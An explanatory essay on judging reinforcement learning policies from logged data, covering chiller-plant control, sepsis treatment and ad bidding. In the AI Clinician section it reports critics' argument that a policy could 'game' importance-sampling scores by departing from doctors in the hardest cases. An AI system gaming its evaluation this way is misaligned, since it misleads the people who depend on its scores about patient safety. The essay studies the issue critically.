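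Logged data from hospitals and plants tend to have opposite problems. Doctors treat similar patients differently, which provides overlap, but they also act on information they don't record. A plant's rule-based supervisor acts on recorded sensor readings, so hidden confounding is less of a concern, apart from manual overrides, but it always takes the same action in the same state. Bloor and colleagues point out that most industrial controllers are deterministic in this way, so the weight falls to zero wherever the new policy chooses a different action, and there is no logged evidence of whether that action would have been better.

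When a logged action differs from the one a new policy would have chosen, an evaluation can still count the logged reward if the two actions are close enough. Alibaba did this with prices when it tested pricing policies for Tmall on old records. An engineer could do the same with temperature setpoints, but a tolerance wide enough to treat 44 °F and 45 °F as the same command may fail to distinguish two policies that differ by only half a degree.

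Even a well-randomized log may not show whether a new policy would do better. Rawat describes a trial of a phone app that sent 44 people suggestions for physical activity at random, up to five times a day for 42 days. Using data from 37 of them, researchers estimated that sending suggestions only at home or work would raise steps in the next half hour by 22% compared with no suggestions, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a narrow interval centred above the old policy's value suggests that deployment is safe, while a wide interval, or one that overlaps zero, suggests that the data can't support a confident claim.

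### Predicting the return instead

Fitted-Q evaluation uses predictions instead of weights. It trains a network to estimate Q for the new policy, repeatedly fitting it to the target

r + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

This resembles Q-learning, except that it uses the action the new policy would take next instead of the action with the highest estimated value. The policy's estimated value is the average of Q(s, π(s)) over the starting states. All 1,000 trajectories in the earlier example would contribute. But where the log has no examples of the new policy's actions, the network has to extrapolate, and the final average doesn't show how much it depends on extrapolation.

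The doubly robust estimator starts with the prediction and uses importance weights to correct its errors. For a single decision, each record contributes

Q(s, π(s)) + w [r − Q(s, a)]

In the earlier condenser water example, treated here as a single decision, the return is −150 if the controller leaves the setpoint alone and −146 if it lowers it. Suppose a network wrongly predicts −150 for both actions, and the old controller chose between them at random with equal probability. The new policy would always lower the setpoint. Fitted-Q evaluation gives −150. In the doubly robust estimate, each record with a lowered setpoint has a weight of 2 and contributes −150 + 2 × (−146 + 150), or −142. The other records have a weight of zero and contribute −150. The average is −146, which is correct.

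For longer sequences, the estimator applies this correction at every step, working backwards. It is called "doubly robust" because it is correct on average if either the predictions or the logged probabilities are right. Any single estimate can still be far off. In one of Rawat's simulations, with 16 decisions and 500 trajectories, the estimator's typical error was 0.76 when both the predictions and the probabilities were right, and 6.4 when only the probabilities were wrong. A prediction model used alone had a typical error of 0.41 even when the model was wrong.

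The table compares the estimators on two of Rawat's test problems. The first is deciding when to replace an engine, with a log of 12 trajectories of four decisions each. Only one trajectory matched the new policy throughout, so it alone determined the importance sampling estimate, with a weight of 16. The second is a longer simulation, with 500 trajectories of 64 decisions each.

| Estimator | Engine problem (true value 2.05) | Typical error with 64 decisions, as a share of the true value |
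|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 2.97 | 285% |
| Per-decision importance sampling | 1.84 | 206% |
| Weighted importance sampling | 2.22 | 29% |
| Prediction model | 2.07 | 3% |
| Doubly robust | 1.69 | 124% |

The prediction model does best, but these problems suit it. The longer problem has only five states and two actions, so the model can learn each combination separately. The engine model learned from 200 extra trajectories. A chiller plant with 50 sensor readings and 12 commands has neither advantage.

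### Rawat's pricing simulation

Rawat ran a harder test in which a shop offers each of 40 customers one of six discounts, from 0% to 25%. The more generous past offers have been, the less attractive any given discount becomes. The task is to rank six pricing policies using 500 logged trajectories. The policies' true values, known from the simulator, range from 3.61 to 3.95, and the best policy offers almost no discounts.

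He compared three kinds of log. In the first, the shop chose every discount at random. In the second, it followed a single policy that maximized immediate profit, with some exploration. The third combined seven past policies, with one policy used for each trajectory. The table shows the correlation between the estimated and true rankings, averaged over ten runs. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no useful information.

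| Log | Fitted-Q evaluation | Doubly robust | Per-decision importance sampling | Effective sample size for the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random discounts | −0.04 | 0.05 | −0.30 | 1.5 |
| One recent policy | −0.33 | −0.17 | −0.65 | 1.6 |
| Several past policies | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 69 |

With random discounts, fitted-Q evaluation was almost useless for ranking the policies. The policy it selected was worse than the best one by 0.21 on average, compared with 0.20 for choosing one of the six at random. The effective sample size was 1.5 out of 500, close to the minimum of 1.

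A log of random discounts can miss states that a good policy would reach, even though every action gets a fair chance in the states the log does contain. When the shop picks discounts at random, the average past discount soon settles near 12 or 13%, and customers come to expect that. If the shop rarely offers discounts, they expect very little. Three-quarters of the states that the best policy visited had average past discounts below the first percentile of the random log. Fitted-Q evaluation had to extrapolate how customers would behave in those states, and it undervalued the best policy by 0.23.

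Buildings have the same problem because they store heat. If a controller draws a new chilled water setpoint at random every five minutes, the walls and furniture respond to the average. The log will include thousands of warm setpoints but no data on how the building behaves after a full day of warm water. Someone has to keep the water warm for a day to get that data.

A log from several past policies does this naturally, since each policy runs long enough to create its own conditions. Using such a log raised fitted-Q's correlation to 0.70 and reduced the loss from a wrong choice to 0.04. However, the test was favourable because four of the six candidates closely matched policies that had already produced part of the log. For a newly learned policy, the effective sample size was still only 1.5, although fitted-Q evaluation estimated its value accurately. Most plants have also run under only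 one or two sets of rules, so their logs are more like Rawat's second kind.

*When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* found that evaluating each candidate policy on a log that suits it confuses the comparison, because the scores then rank pairs of policies and logs, and a policy could rank first because its log was better.

### BCOOLER's networks that ignored the actions

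Luo and colleagues trained BCOOLER's early networks on less than a year of logs recorded under the old rules. The networks predicted energy use well even though their predictions didn't depend on the actions, because the weather and the building's load explain most of the variation. A network can predict well by learning that energy use is higher on hot afternoons. But these networks couldn't help a controller choose among 100,000 possible commands, because they predicted the same energy use for all of them.

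Ordinary prediction error could not reveal the fault, so the team tested how predictions changed when only one action changed, such as a chiller setpoint. Another test changed the number of chillers running. In logged hours with similar outdoor conditions, two chillers used more energy than one when the building's load was about 200 tons, and less when it was about 800 tons. The team took a logged moment with two chillers running, changed the number to one, and compared the predicted change in energy with the expected change. They eventually checked a few dozen such relationships and combined the errors into one score, which became the main basis for deciding whether to deploy a new model.

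To make the networks use the actions, the team gave each group of predictions only the commands that directly affect it and a few relevant sensor readings, keeping 50 of the 176 available readings in all. They accepted that restricting the inputs sometimes made the ordinary prediction error worse. The model still didn't learn how the number of condenser water pumps affects energy use. The team then discarded the data collected under the old rules and trained only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, although the old rules had produced about ten times as much.

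These tests are probably the most useful precaution described here for a plant with a deterministic controller, because they check exactly what a model cannot learn from the log. But engineers can only test relationships they already know, so a model could pass and still be wrong about an unfamiliar combination of commands. Some of the expected values also came from the same logs, so hidden confounding could distort them.

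### Held-out data and the choice of a policy

Engineers also check models and policies on data held out from training, because a policy nearly always looks better on the data that produced it. But a good score on held-out data does not guarantee good control. *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (2026) compared the training error of successive versions of a policy with their performance in a simulated semiconductor factory. The relationship was weak, and versions with lower error did not consistently perform better.

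In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model selected a controller for a simulated walking robot, largely by how accurately each candidate predicted the logged actions in the states with the best recorded returns. The chosen controller scored 3.72 in the simulator, on a scale where 100 is expert performance. Small errors in imitation can lead a walking robot into positions that the log doesn't contain, where the controller's errors may be much larger.

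A held-out test may cover little. In *Deploying Reinforcement Learning based Economizer Optimization at Scale*, Cui, Yap and colleagues (2023) trained policies to decide when Amazon's rooftop cooling units should draw in outdoor air instead of cooling indoor air mechanically. They tested one unit on one held-out month and estimated that RL would use 5% less power than the industry's standard settings. They calculated the estimate with a physics formula that assumed constant airflow and a constant supply temperature. They had also used this formula as the reward, so the held-out month tested the policy in new weather but not the formula.

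Amazon then used the method to produce hourly recommendations for more than 10,000 units at over 200 sites. Operators review the recommended settings and enter them by hand. Cui and colleagues estimate annual savings of more than $250,000, or roughly $25 per unit, but withhold the live results as proprietary. They concede that each hour's decision could be optimized separately, without RL. This makes evaluation easier because there is no long sequence of decisions to match, but the estimated saving still depends on the formula.

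Some researchers discard policies whose actions differ too much from the logged ones before comparing estimated returns. *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025) kept the 10% of candidate policies whose actions were most similar to those in the log, then chose the one with the highest fitted-Q estimate. This should remove many policies with overestimated returns. But it compares actions only in logged states, so it could miss the problem in Rawat's simulation, where the best policy led to states the log hardly contained.

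Choosing an estimator is also a problem, since estimates from different methods can differ as widely as they did for the engine. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) offers a way to test rules for choosing among estimates, by generating logs from a simulated system whose true values are known and checking which rule chooses well. The owner of a real plant can't be sure that the simulated system is similar enough. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) also starts with known answers, for one-step decisions whose results arrive late. A single score from a fixed log ranked possible reward functions in the wrong order, and the paper reports the same kinds of failure in a production system.

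Offline estimates still help reject bad candidates without a live test, and some companies require them. Rawat reports that Meta's platform requires a counterfactual evaluation before any launch. Meta has also used a simulator to choose among bidding policies.

### Shadow mode as a test

Shadow mode exposes a policy to live data, including late readings and unusual weather. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) measured what this adds to isolated tests of software updates for embodied agents such as robots. The isolated tests found an average of 24 cases per run in which an update departed from its operating policy, and shadow mode found 17 more. The isolated tests missed every case of unstable retrying, which appeared only under live timing.

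To judge the commands themselves, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* proposes a risk score:

risk = C(s, new command) − C(s, old command)

C is a model's prediction of the cost of a command in state *s*, and a positive score means the new command looks worse. The textbook, which discusses communication networks here, recommends continuing until the score is stable across different traffic conditions and equipment failures. For a chiller plant, that would mean waiting through hot and cold weather and at least one machine failure. The score's reliability depends on the accuracy of the cost model. BCOOLER's early networks predicted the same energy use whatever the controller did, so they would have given every command a score of zero. Tests like Luo and colleagues' should therefore come first.

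In shadow mode, a policy also never receives the results of its own decisions. A faulty policy might always propose a chilled water setpoint half a degree Fahrenheit above the current one. While the old controller keeps the setpoint at 44 °F, the policy proposes 44.5 °F every time and looks harmless. If the policy controlled the plant, the setpoint would reach BCOOLER's upper limit of 52 °F in 80 minutes.

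*Learning to Act with Task Progress* (2026) found that two language-model agents chose the reference action almost equally often when given recorded histories (49.1% and 48.4% of the time), but their success rates differed when they had to act on histories created by their own earlier choices. Agreement with the old controller is also a weak measure because a policy that always agrees with it can't improve on it.

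*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of software that manages IT systems, ranks tests on a ladder from static logs, through replay, isolated trials and shadow mode, to limited live action. Under its rule, a claim "may never be promoted above the highest rung actually evaluated", so good results in shadow mode can justify a small live trial but not a promise of savings.

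Live trials can add to the evidence from logged data. In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) used RL to control magnetic coils that hold hot plasma at the right height in a fusion device. They first tested a fixed policy in simulators rebuilt from the records of four earlier experiments, and it tracked the target in all of them. They then let RL control the real device for short, preset periods in more than ten experiments. In seven of these, they compared 100 milliseconds of RL with the 100 milliseconds of PID control just before it. Both typically kept the plasma an average of 1 to 5 mm from its target, and RL used less coil voltage in all seven.

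In one of the seven, RL stayed in control for another 100 milliseconds while the plasma current was falling. The plasma drifted from its target and its oscillations grew. Xing and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between their model and the changing plasma. The comparison with PID covered only the steadier period before the current fell, so it doesn't show whether PID would have done better.

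## Sepsis treatment, where the reward is survival

Xing and colleagues could test on old records and then run a tenth of a second of real control. Researchers cannot try a sepsis treatment policy on a patient that briefly, so they have judged these policies almost entirely on the records of past patients.

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Blood vessels relax, blood pressure falls, and the organs may get too little oxygen. Doctors treat the infection with antibiotics and raise the blood pressure with intravenous fluids, which increase the volume of blood, and vasopressors such as norepinephrine, which tighten the blood vessels. They usually aim for a mean arterial pressure (roughly, the average over a heartbeat) of at least 65 mmHg. Excess fluid builds up in the body and can damage organs, and vasopressors can cause bleeding or a stroke if they raise the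 pressure too high. Doctors have no agreed way to find the right doses for an individual, and practice varies widely.

### The AI Clinician

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) tried to learn better doses from 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital. Their system, the AI Clinician, divides a period of up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis into four-hour steps.

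At each step, 48 variables describe the patient, including age, vital signs, laboratory results and treatment received. A clustering algorithm groups similar descriptions into 750 states. Each action combines one of five fluid doses with one of five vasopressor doses, which gives 25 choices. The lowest dose of each is zero. The reward comes only at the end and is 100 if the patient is alive after 90 days or −100 if the patient has died. The discount factor is 0.99 per step.

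With so few states and actions, the learner doesn't need a neural network. It counts how often each action in each state led to each possible next state, ignores transitions that occurred fewer than five times, and turns the counts into probabilities. Policy iteration then finds the policy with the highest expected return under those probabilities. Ignoring rare transitions also stops the policy from recommending doses that doctors almost never gave in similar cases.

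Komorowski and colleagues repeated this process with 500 random selections of training patients. They scored each policy by weighted importance sampling on patients left out of its training, and kept the one whose score had the highest lower confidence limit. They tested it on a second database, with 79,073 admissions to 128 intensive care units across the United States. In that database, the outcome was whether the patient survived the hospital stay.

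On the second database, the policy scored 84.5 and the doctors 56.9. The doctors' score is about what one would expect. A stay in the Boston records lasted about 14 steps, which discounts the 100 points for survival to about 87. With the second database's hospital mortality of 16.4%, that gives a score of about 58. By the same calculation, the policy's 84.5 implies a mortality of less than 2%. Even if the stays were very short, with almost no discounting, it would imply about 8%, half the real rate. Changing the doses of two treatments is unlikely to save so many people, so the policy's estimated score is probably too high.

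On average, the policy recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and it would have given vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give doses close to the recommended ones. But confounding could explain this, because the sickest patients often receive unusually large doses and die more often anyway.

Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, a 2018 press release, reported that the system's decisions matched or beat the doctors' 98% of the time. No doctor had followed the system's advice, so any advantage over the doctors' decisions could only be estimated.

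### The dispute over the score

*Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) begins its critique with a result from the original paper. Komorowski and colleagues had also scored a policy that never gives either drug, and in most of the 500 models it scored higher than the doctors. Jeter and colleagues considered it implausible that intensive care patients would do better, on average, without treatment, and concluded that something was wrong with the model, the evaluation, or both.

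They mainly suspected importance sampling, because it gives little weight to cases where the new policy disagrees with the doctors. Suppose 80 of 100 patients are mildly ill, receive no drugs, and survive. The other 20 are severely ill, and 10 of them die despite treatment. If survival earns 100 points, death earns −100, and there is no discounting, the doctors average 80. The zero-drug policy scores 100, because it agrees with the doctors only on the mild cases, so only those records count. The records don't show what would have happened to the severely ill patients without treatment.

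The underlying problem is a lack of overlap between the evaluated policy and what doctors did. If doctors had left a few severely ill patients untreated, those records would have received large weights and probably lowered the score. Komorowski and colleagues tried to keep more records in use by having the evaluated policy depart from its recommendation 1% of the time. When a doctor's treatment differs from the recommendation, the record's weight then shrinks instead of falling to zero, but the effect is similar.

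Jeter and colleagues argue that a policy can therefore learn to "game the system" by acting differently from doctors in difficult cases. The policy's score mostly leaves out patients who died despite good care, while the doctors' score includes them. It is doubtful that the policy learns to do this, because policy iteration never uses the importance sampling score. But its developers used that score to choose among 500 policies, which could favour one that disagrees with doctors about the sickest patients. The second database protects against choosing a policy that was merely lucky on the first, but it doesn't remove this bias, because the developers used the same estimator on both. The records can't show whether gaming occurred, because that depends on how the chosen policy would have affected patients.

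Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the zero-drug score can't fairly be compared with the others because it uses only patients who received no drugs, and they were the healthiest. They deny that the AI Clinician benefits in the same way, since it recommends vasopressors more often than doctors gave them and so resembles the zero-drug policy less than the doctors do. They argue that if a bias towards healthy patients had been important, the system would mostly have recommended no treatment. They add that when the policy and the doctors disagree, the records provide little evidence about either, regardless of which was right.

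This is a good answer to the suggestion that the AI Clinician learned to withhold treatment, but it doesn't show that the score is accurate. A policy could recommend plenty of vasopressor and still agree with doctors mainly about the easier cases. A better test would compare the severity of illness in the patients given most of the weight with that in the whole group. It would also help to know the effective sample size, which was only a few dozen for the sepsis policy that Gottesman and colleagues examined.

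The reply provides some evidence about overlap. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the doctors' decisions in the training data matched the recommended action. Komorowski and colleagues present this as a sign of safety, since the system chooses among treatments that doctors use. But in the other 237 states, nearly a third, at most 5% of decisions matched, so the recommendation is based on a small minority of cases.

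### Low blood pressure and distant rewards

Jeter and colleagues also built their own version of the system, with one-hour steps instead of four-hour ones. They used 5,366 of the Boston patients, all of whom had received both fluids and vasopressors. Of this sicker group, 40% died. The resulting policy scored well, but in one published example it recommended no treatment for hours while the patient's blood pressure was below 65 mmHg. They concluded that the policy had failed to learn when a patient needs treatment.

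The reply objects that different patients and a different model can't show what the AI Clinician would do. Selecting only patients who received both treatments also leaves out one of the hardest decisions, whether to start a treatment at all. The example was also unusual, because the patient's real doctors had tolerated a pressure of about 50 mmHg for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor, presumably for a reason missing from the data. These are strong objections. The reconstruction shows that the general method can produce a worrying recommendation, but it isn't evidence that the published policy would do the same.

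Jeter and colleagues also make a broader criticism of the reward. Because it depends only on survival, they argue, the learner gets no credit for restoring blood pressure and may miss the connection between pressure and treatment. Komorowski and colleagues answer that better readings don't always mean better survival, and that experienced doctors warn junior colleagues against "making the numbers look good". Trials have found no difference in mortality between blood pressure targets, and some treatments that improved urine output or oxygen levels led to more deaths.

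This is a sound reason to reward survival, but doing so gives the learner little information. The Boston admissions provide 17,083 rewards, about as many as a chiller plant produces in two months of five-minute steps. Each reward has to be divided among a dozen or so treatment decisions, and it also depends on many other factors, such as the patient's age and the kind of infection.

Four-hour steps make this harder. Within one step, blood pressure can fall, a doctor can give a vasopressor, and the pressure can recover. The record may then show a vasopressor alongside a normal average pressure, and the algorithm might learn to recommend the drug for patients with normal pressure. Komorowski and colleagues agree that four hours is coarse and call it a compromise with the available data. But they argue that giving vasopressors to more patients would not necessarily be a mistake, noting that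 a randomized trial after their original paper found that starting norepinephrine earlier improved control of shock.

To show that their model fitted the data, they simulated 2.5 million patient stays with doses chosen by the doctors' policy. The simulated mortality was 22.47%, almost exactly the real 22.5%. The test shows that the model reproduces the average result of past treatment, but it doesn't show how well the model predicts the effect of the AI Clinician's doses.

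The two sides also disagree about the second database. In the Boston data, patients who received much less fluid than recommended had nearly double the mortality. In the second database, receiving up to 1.2 litres less made no apparent difference, which Jeter and colleagues took as a sign that the policy did not generalize. Komorowski and colleagues attribute some of the discrepancy to the small Boston test set of 3,417 patients. They also acknowledge a flaw in the graphs, which average the difference in dose over each patient's stay. A patient who received a litre more than recommended and later a litre less would count as having received exactly the recommended dose. This weakens the original finding that patients whose doses matched the policy did best.

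Komorowski and colleagues agree that the system should not be used yet, calling it a proof of concept that is "nowhere near ready" to serve as a medical device.

### Four hazards defined by experts

Some of the same researchers later tested the AI Clinician for specific mistakes. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defines four hazardous decisions, based on expert opinion and earlier research. Two of the definitions include central venous pressure, which is measured near the heart and roughly indicates how much fluid the circulation holds. The table shows how often each situation arose in the Boston records and how often the doctors' choice was unsafe by these definitions.

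| Unsafe decision | Situation | Times it arose | Doctors' unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid | Blood pressure below 55 mmHg | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| Maximum vasopressor | Blood pressure above 95 mmHg | 118,869 | 2,986 (3%) |
| No fluid | Low blood pressure and low central venous pressure | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| Maximum fluid | Normal blood pressure, over 10 litres of accumulated fluid and high central venous pressure | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

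Across 984,269 decision points, Festor and colleagues counted 21,489 unsafe choices by doctors and 20,079 by the original AI Clinician. The AI Clinician made fewer unsafe choices in three of the four situations, and the difference in the third row of the table was not statistically significant. The doctors' counts for the four situations add up to exactly 1,000 more than their reported total, which may be because the situations overlap or because one of the figures is wrong.

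The first row, which is directly relevant to the dispute with Jeter and colleagues, shows that the AI Clinician left very low blood pressure untreated less often than the doctors did. This is better evidence about the published system than one patient in a reconstruction of it, although the main threshold was 55 mmHg rather than the usual target of 65.

The researchers then retrained the system with a penalty of 30 points for each unsafe decision in the records, a size they chose by trial and error. The number of unsafe recommendations fell to 18,929, 12% below the doctors' total and 6% below the original system's. One likely reason the penalty did not eliminate them is that the policy makes the same recommendation for every patient in a given state, even though their blood pressures can differ. A filter that checked each patient's readings against the four definitions could block all the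 unsafe recommendations.

Festor and colleagues report that the retrained policy was safer and performed nearly as well as the original, with an estimated value of 90, compared with 99.5 for the original and 0 for the doctors. These values are hard to believe. If survival and death still counted for 100 and −100, a score of 0 would mean that about half the doctors' patients died, but only about a fifth did. A score of 99.5 would mean almost nobody died under the original policy. The estimates therefore can't show how much the penalty reduced survival.

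Counting hazardous recommendations is more dependable because it doesn't require guessing what would have happened to the patient. If a system recommends the maximum dose of fluid for someone who already has too much, a doctor can recognize the mistake before anyone acts on it. But the counts can't show that patients would live longer, and Festor and colleagues did not compare outcomes.

These results also don't prove that the system is safer than doctors. Patients with untreated low blood pressure tended to be less seriously ill, so their doctors may have decided to tolerate it. Others may have been close to death and no longer receiving treatment to prolong life, although the researchers tried to exclude such patients. Some patients with bleeding around the brain need high blood pressure. If many of the doctors' "unsafe" choices were deliberate and correct, the system's lower count of such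 choices could mean that it ignored something the doctors knew.

The definitions also cover only some of the possible mistakes. The four situations account for about 16% of decision points, and there is no agreed threshold for low blood pressure. Festor and colleagues name other hazards they would want to include in a finished system, such as giving a large dose of fluid to someone with heart failure.

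### When to start vasopressin

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2025) addresses a narrower decision. Patients in septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis, usually receive the vasopressor norepinephrine first. Doctors may then add a second one, vasopressin, but trials have not established the best time to add it. Each hour, the learned rule decides only whether to start vasopressin.

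The researchers trained the rule on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals. They tested it on 628 other patients from those hospitals and on 10,217 from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States. In this outside group, doctors had given vasopressin to 31% of patients, while the rule would have given it to 87%. It would also have started the drug at a median of four hours after the onset of shock instead of five, and at a lower dose of norepinephrine.

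In each hourly period, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower (95% confidence interval 9% to 27%) when the doctors' action matched the rule, after adjustment for recorded differences between patients. Matching the rule was also associated with much lower odds of needing a machine to replace kidney function, but not of needing a ventilator. Importance sampling also favoured the rule.

The reward was quite different from the AI Clinician's. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a May 2025 critique for intensive care doctors, lists its parts:

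- 1 point for each hour survived
- −20 points for death
- 1 point each for a fall in lactate (a substance that tends to rise when tissues lack oxygen), for the recovery of low blood pressure to 65 mmHg, and for a reduction in norepinephrine
- 3 points for an improvement in a score of organ failure

Such frequent rewards give the learner the short-term information that Jeter and colleagues found missing from the AI Clinician. But according to the critique, the weights on these rewards produce an odd result. A patient who leaves intensive care for an ordinary ward after 24 hours earns 24 points for survival. A patient who dies in intensive care after 44 hours earns 44 points and loses 20, which also makes 24. Leaving aside the other rewards, the study's discount factor of 0.99 per hour gives the patient who dies a slightly higher score, about 23 points to 21.

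The findings were sensitive to these choices. When Kalimouttou and colleagues gave each part of the reward the same weight, or used two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps, the results were no longer statistically significant. With a discount factor of 0.95, the reduction in the odds of death shrank to 9%, and the confidence interval included an odds ratio of 1. A treatment rule that doctors could rely on should not depend so heavily on the length of the time step.

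Hidden confounding is another concern. The researchers calculated an E-value of 1.46, which means an unrecorded factor could explain away the result if it were associated with both following the rule and the risk of death by a ratio of about 1.46 each. Associations of that size are fairly modest. The data did not include the source of the infection or how quickly doctors controlled it, and either could plausibly have a large effect on survival. Two checks designed to expose false associations found none, which is mildly reassuring.

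The difference between 87% and 31% also means that, for more than half the patients, the rule recommended a drug their doctors never gave. The Bottom Line notes that the learning method could, without penalty, select actions that nobody had taken in a similar situation. Earlier randomized trials of vasopressin did not show a significant reduction in deaths. Those trials didn't test this rule, but they are a reason to be cautious about a benefit found only in records. Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomized trials before anyone uses the rule at the bedside.

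### What has been used on patients

As of late 2026, there appears to be no published study in which an RL policy guided the treatment of patients with sepsis, and no randomized trial of one. The AI Clinician has come closest. *AI Clinician XP1*, the Health Research Authority's summary of a study that received ethical approval in Britain in 2022, describes a shadow-mode test at two National Health Service trusts. According to Syfrah (2023), a website that reproduces trial registry entries, the researchers showed batches of patient data to off-duty doctors.

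The next study, XP2, was to run the system in real time at the bedside in four London intensive care units, with 64 participants. Doctors would record whether they agreed with each suggested dose and whether it changed their prescription. The registry entry gives dates from February to June 2023 but was last updated just before the planned start. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* lists the study as not yet enrolling, and neither page shows that any patient took part.

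Other studies have asked hospital staff to respond to the AI Clinician's advice without using it to treat patients. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used 24 patient scenarios. For *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management*, Micocci, Kettley-Linsell and colleagues (2024) interviewed a small group of London doctors and nurses, some of them about a single past case. In that case, the system recommended more fluid and less vasopressor than the patient had received, the opposite of what it recommends on average. The staff mostly welcomed advice that agreed with their own judgement, and wanted a colleague's opinion when it didn't.

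Some other AI systems for sepsis have stronger evidence, but they don't use RL to choose doses. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a 2025 review, describes TREWS, a hospital warning system that detects possible sepsis. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when staff responded to its alerts within three hours than when they didn't. Clinical Trials Arena reports a randomized trial of a tool that gives doctors feedback on whether they have followed a standard set of treatment steps. Compliance rose from 70.1% to 82.9%, with no significant effect on deaths within 30 days.

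The closest bedside test of RL was in insulin dosing. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, trained a system on the records of 12,981 hospital patients in China. One part predicts how a patient's blood glucose will change, and the other learns to choose insulin doses by testing them against those predictions. The second part is also trained to imitate doctors, which keeps its doses within the range they usually prescribe.

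The team tested the system in stages. They first compared it with 15 doctors on 40 past cases, using an expert panel's doses as the standard. The system's average error was 1.18 units of insulin, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors and 0.95 for senior ones. They then tested it on a second group of past cases and prospectively in a hospital. Finally, in a clinical trial with 16 patients, average blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol per litre, within the system's target range of 3.9 to 10.0.

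Insulin dosing is a much easier problem for RL than sepsis treatment. Staff measure glucose several times a day, it responds to a dose within hours, and doctors broadly agree on a safe range. Staff can therefore spot a bad insulin recommendation quickly, whereas a death weeks after sepsis can't easily be traced to one dose of fluid.

The trial had no control group, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from RL. Patients with high glucose often improve in hospital under ordinary care. None of the 16 patients had a severe episode of low blood glucose, but with a sample this small, the true risk could still be as high as about 17% (at 95% confidence).

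## Advertising bids, where the reward is a prediction and rivals learn too

Advertising platforms get the quick, plentiful feedback that hospitals lack, because they run thousands of auctions a second and can try a new controller on a random share of them. This lets them measure very small improvements, but the meaning of the improved number is often less clear than in a cooling plant.

### Bidding under a budget

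When someone opens a page with space for an ad, the platform auctions that showing, called an impression. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. There are too many auctions for people to consider each one, so advertisers set a goal and a budget and let software bid. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal and Badanidiyuru, 2024) describes three common goals. An advertiser can ask for as many clicks as a daily budget will buy, for as many conversions (sales or sign-ups) as possible at or below a target average cost, or for a target return, which also accounts for the value of each conversion.

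With a budget B, the simplest version of the problem is

maximize Σ v x, subject to Σ p x ≤ B

where v is an impression's value, p is its price, and x is 1 if the bidder wins it and 0 if not. A common approach is to bid λv. If v is a 3% predicted chance of a sale and λ is $20, the bid is 60 cents. With λ too high, the budget runs out by noon and the bidder misses cheap impressions in the evening. With λ too low, money is left over. A controller therefore adjusts λ during the day, rather as a supervisor adjusts a setpoint. It can even use the proportional-integral formula that holds a chiller's temperature, with the error defined as the gap between the share of the budget spent and the share of opportunities that have passed.

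A cooling plant's meter measures the energy used, whereas an ad bidder's reward often depends on a prediction that someone will buy, or on a rule that credits a sale to an ad. Other bidders also respond to the controller's bids, unlike the weather in cooling.

### How Meta tuned its bidder

Meta's existing bidder was a formula with about two dozen adjustable parameters. Every minute, it chose one number for each campaign, which the platform multiplied by the predicted chance of a conversion in each auction. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Production Bidding Policies* (Korenkevych, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) used RL to find better parameters.

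They first added noise to the live bidder, multiplying each bid by a random factor with a standard deviation of 5%. A $1.00 bid usually fell between $0.95 and $1.05. The noise gave the log the variety that records from rule-based plants lack, but it also reduced performance by about 0.5%. That was close to the most the company would accept for two weeks, even on a small share of traffic.

The log covered about 200,000 campaigns of up to a week each, or 1.2 billion one-minute steps. Campaigns lasted just over four days on average, because some ran out of budget early and some advertisers stopped.

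Training took place offline and started from the existing parameters. A neural network estimated Q, the expected value of the impressions that a campaign would win after a given bid, and the learner adjusted the formula's parameters to raise that estimate. To discourage unfamiliar bids, the network's training also minimized a penalty:

α × [log Σ exp Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a_old)]

The first term covers bids from half to one and a half times the existing bid, and is large if any of them has a high estimate. The second term covers bids the old bidder would make with its added noise. Minimizing the difference between the two terms lowers the estimates for unfamiliar bids relative to familiar ones.

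The team could not tell from the log which version of the trained policy was best, and live tests were expensive, so it used a simulator with 100 campaign configurations to choose the penalty weight α and check how long to train. With α at 0 or 0.01, performance swung abruptly. At 1.0, the policy barely changed. At 0.1, it stayed more than 0.5% better than the old bidder after 400,000 training steps. The team then used the chosen settings to train the final policy on the real log rather than on simulated auctions. An error in the simulator could still make those settings too bold or too cautious.

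Finally, the team installed only the new parameters, so engineers could still inspect the formula and run it on the same software. But this limits the bidder to strategies the old formula can express.

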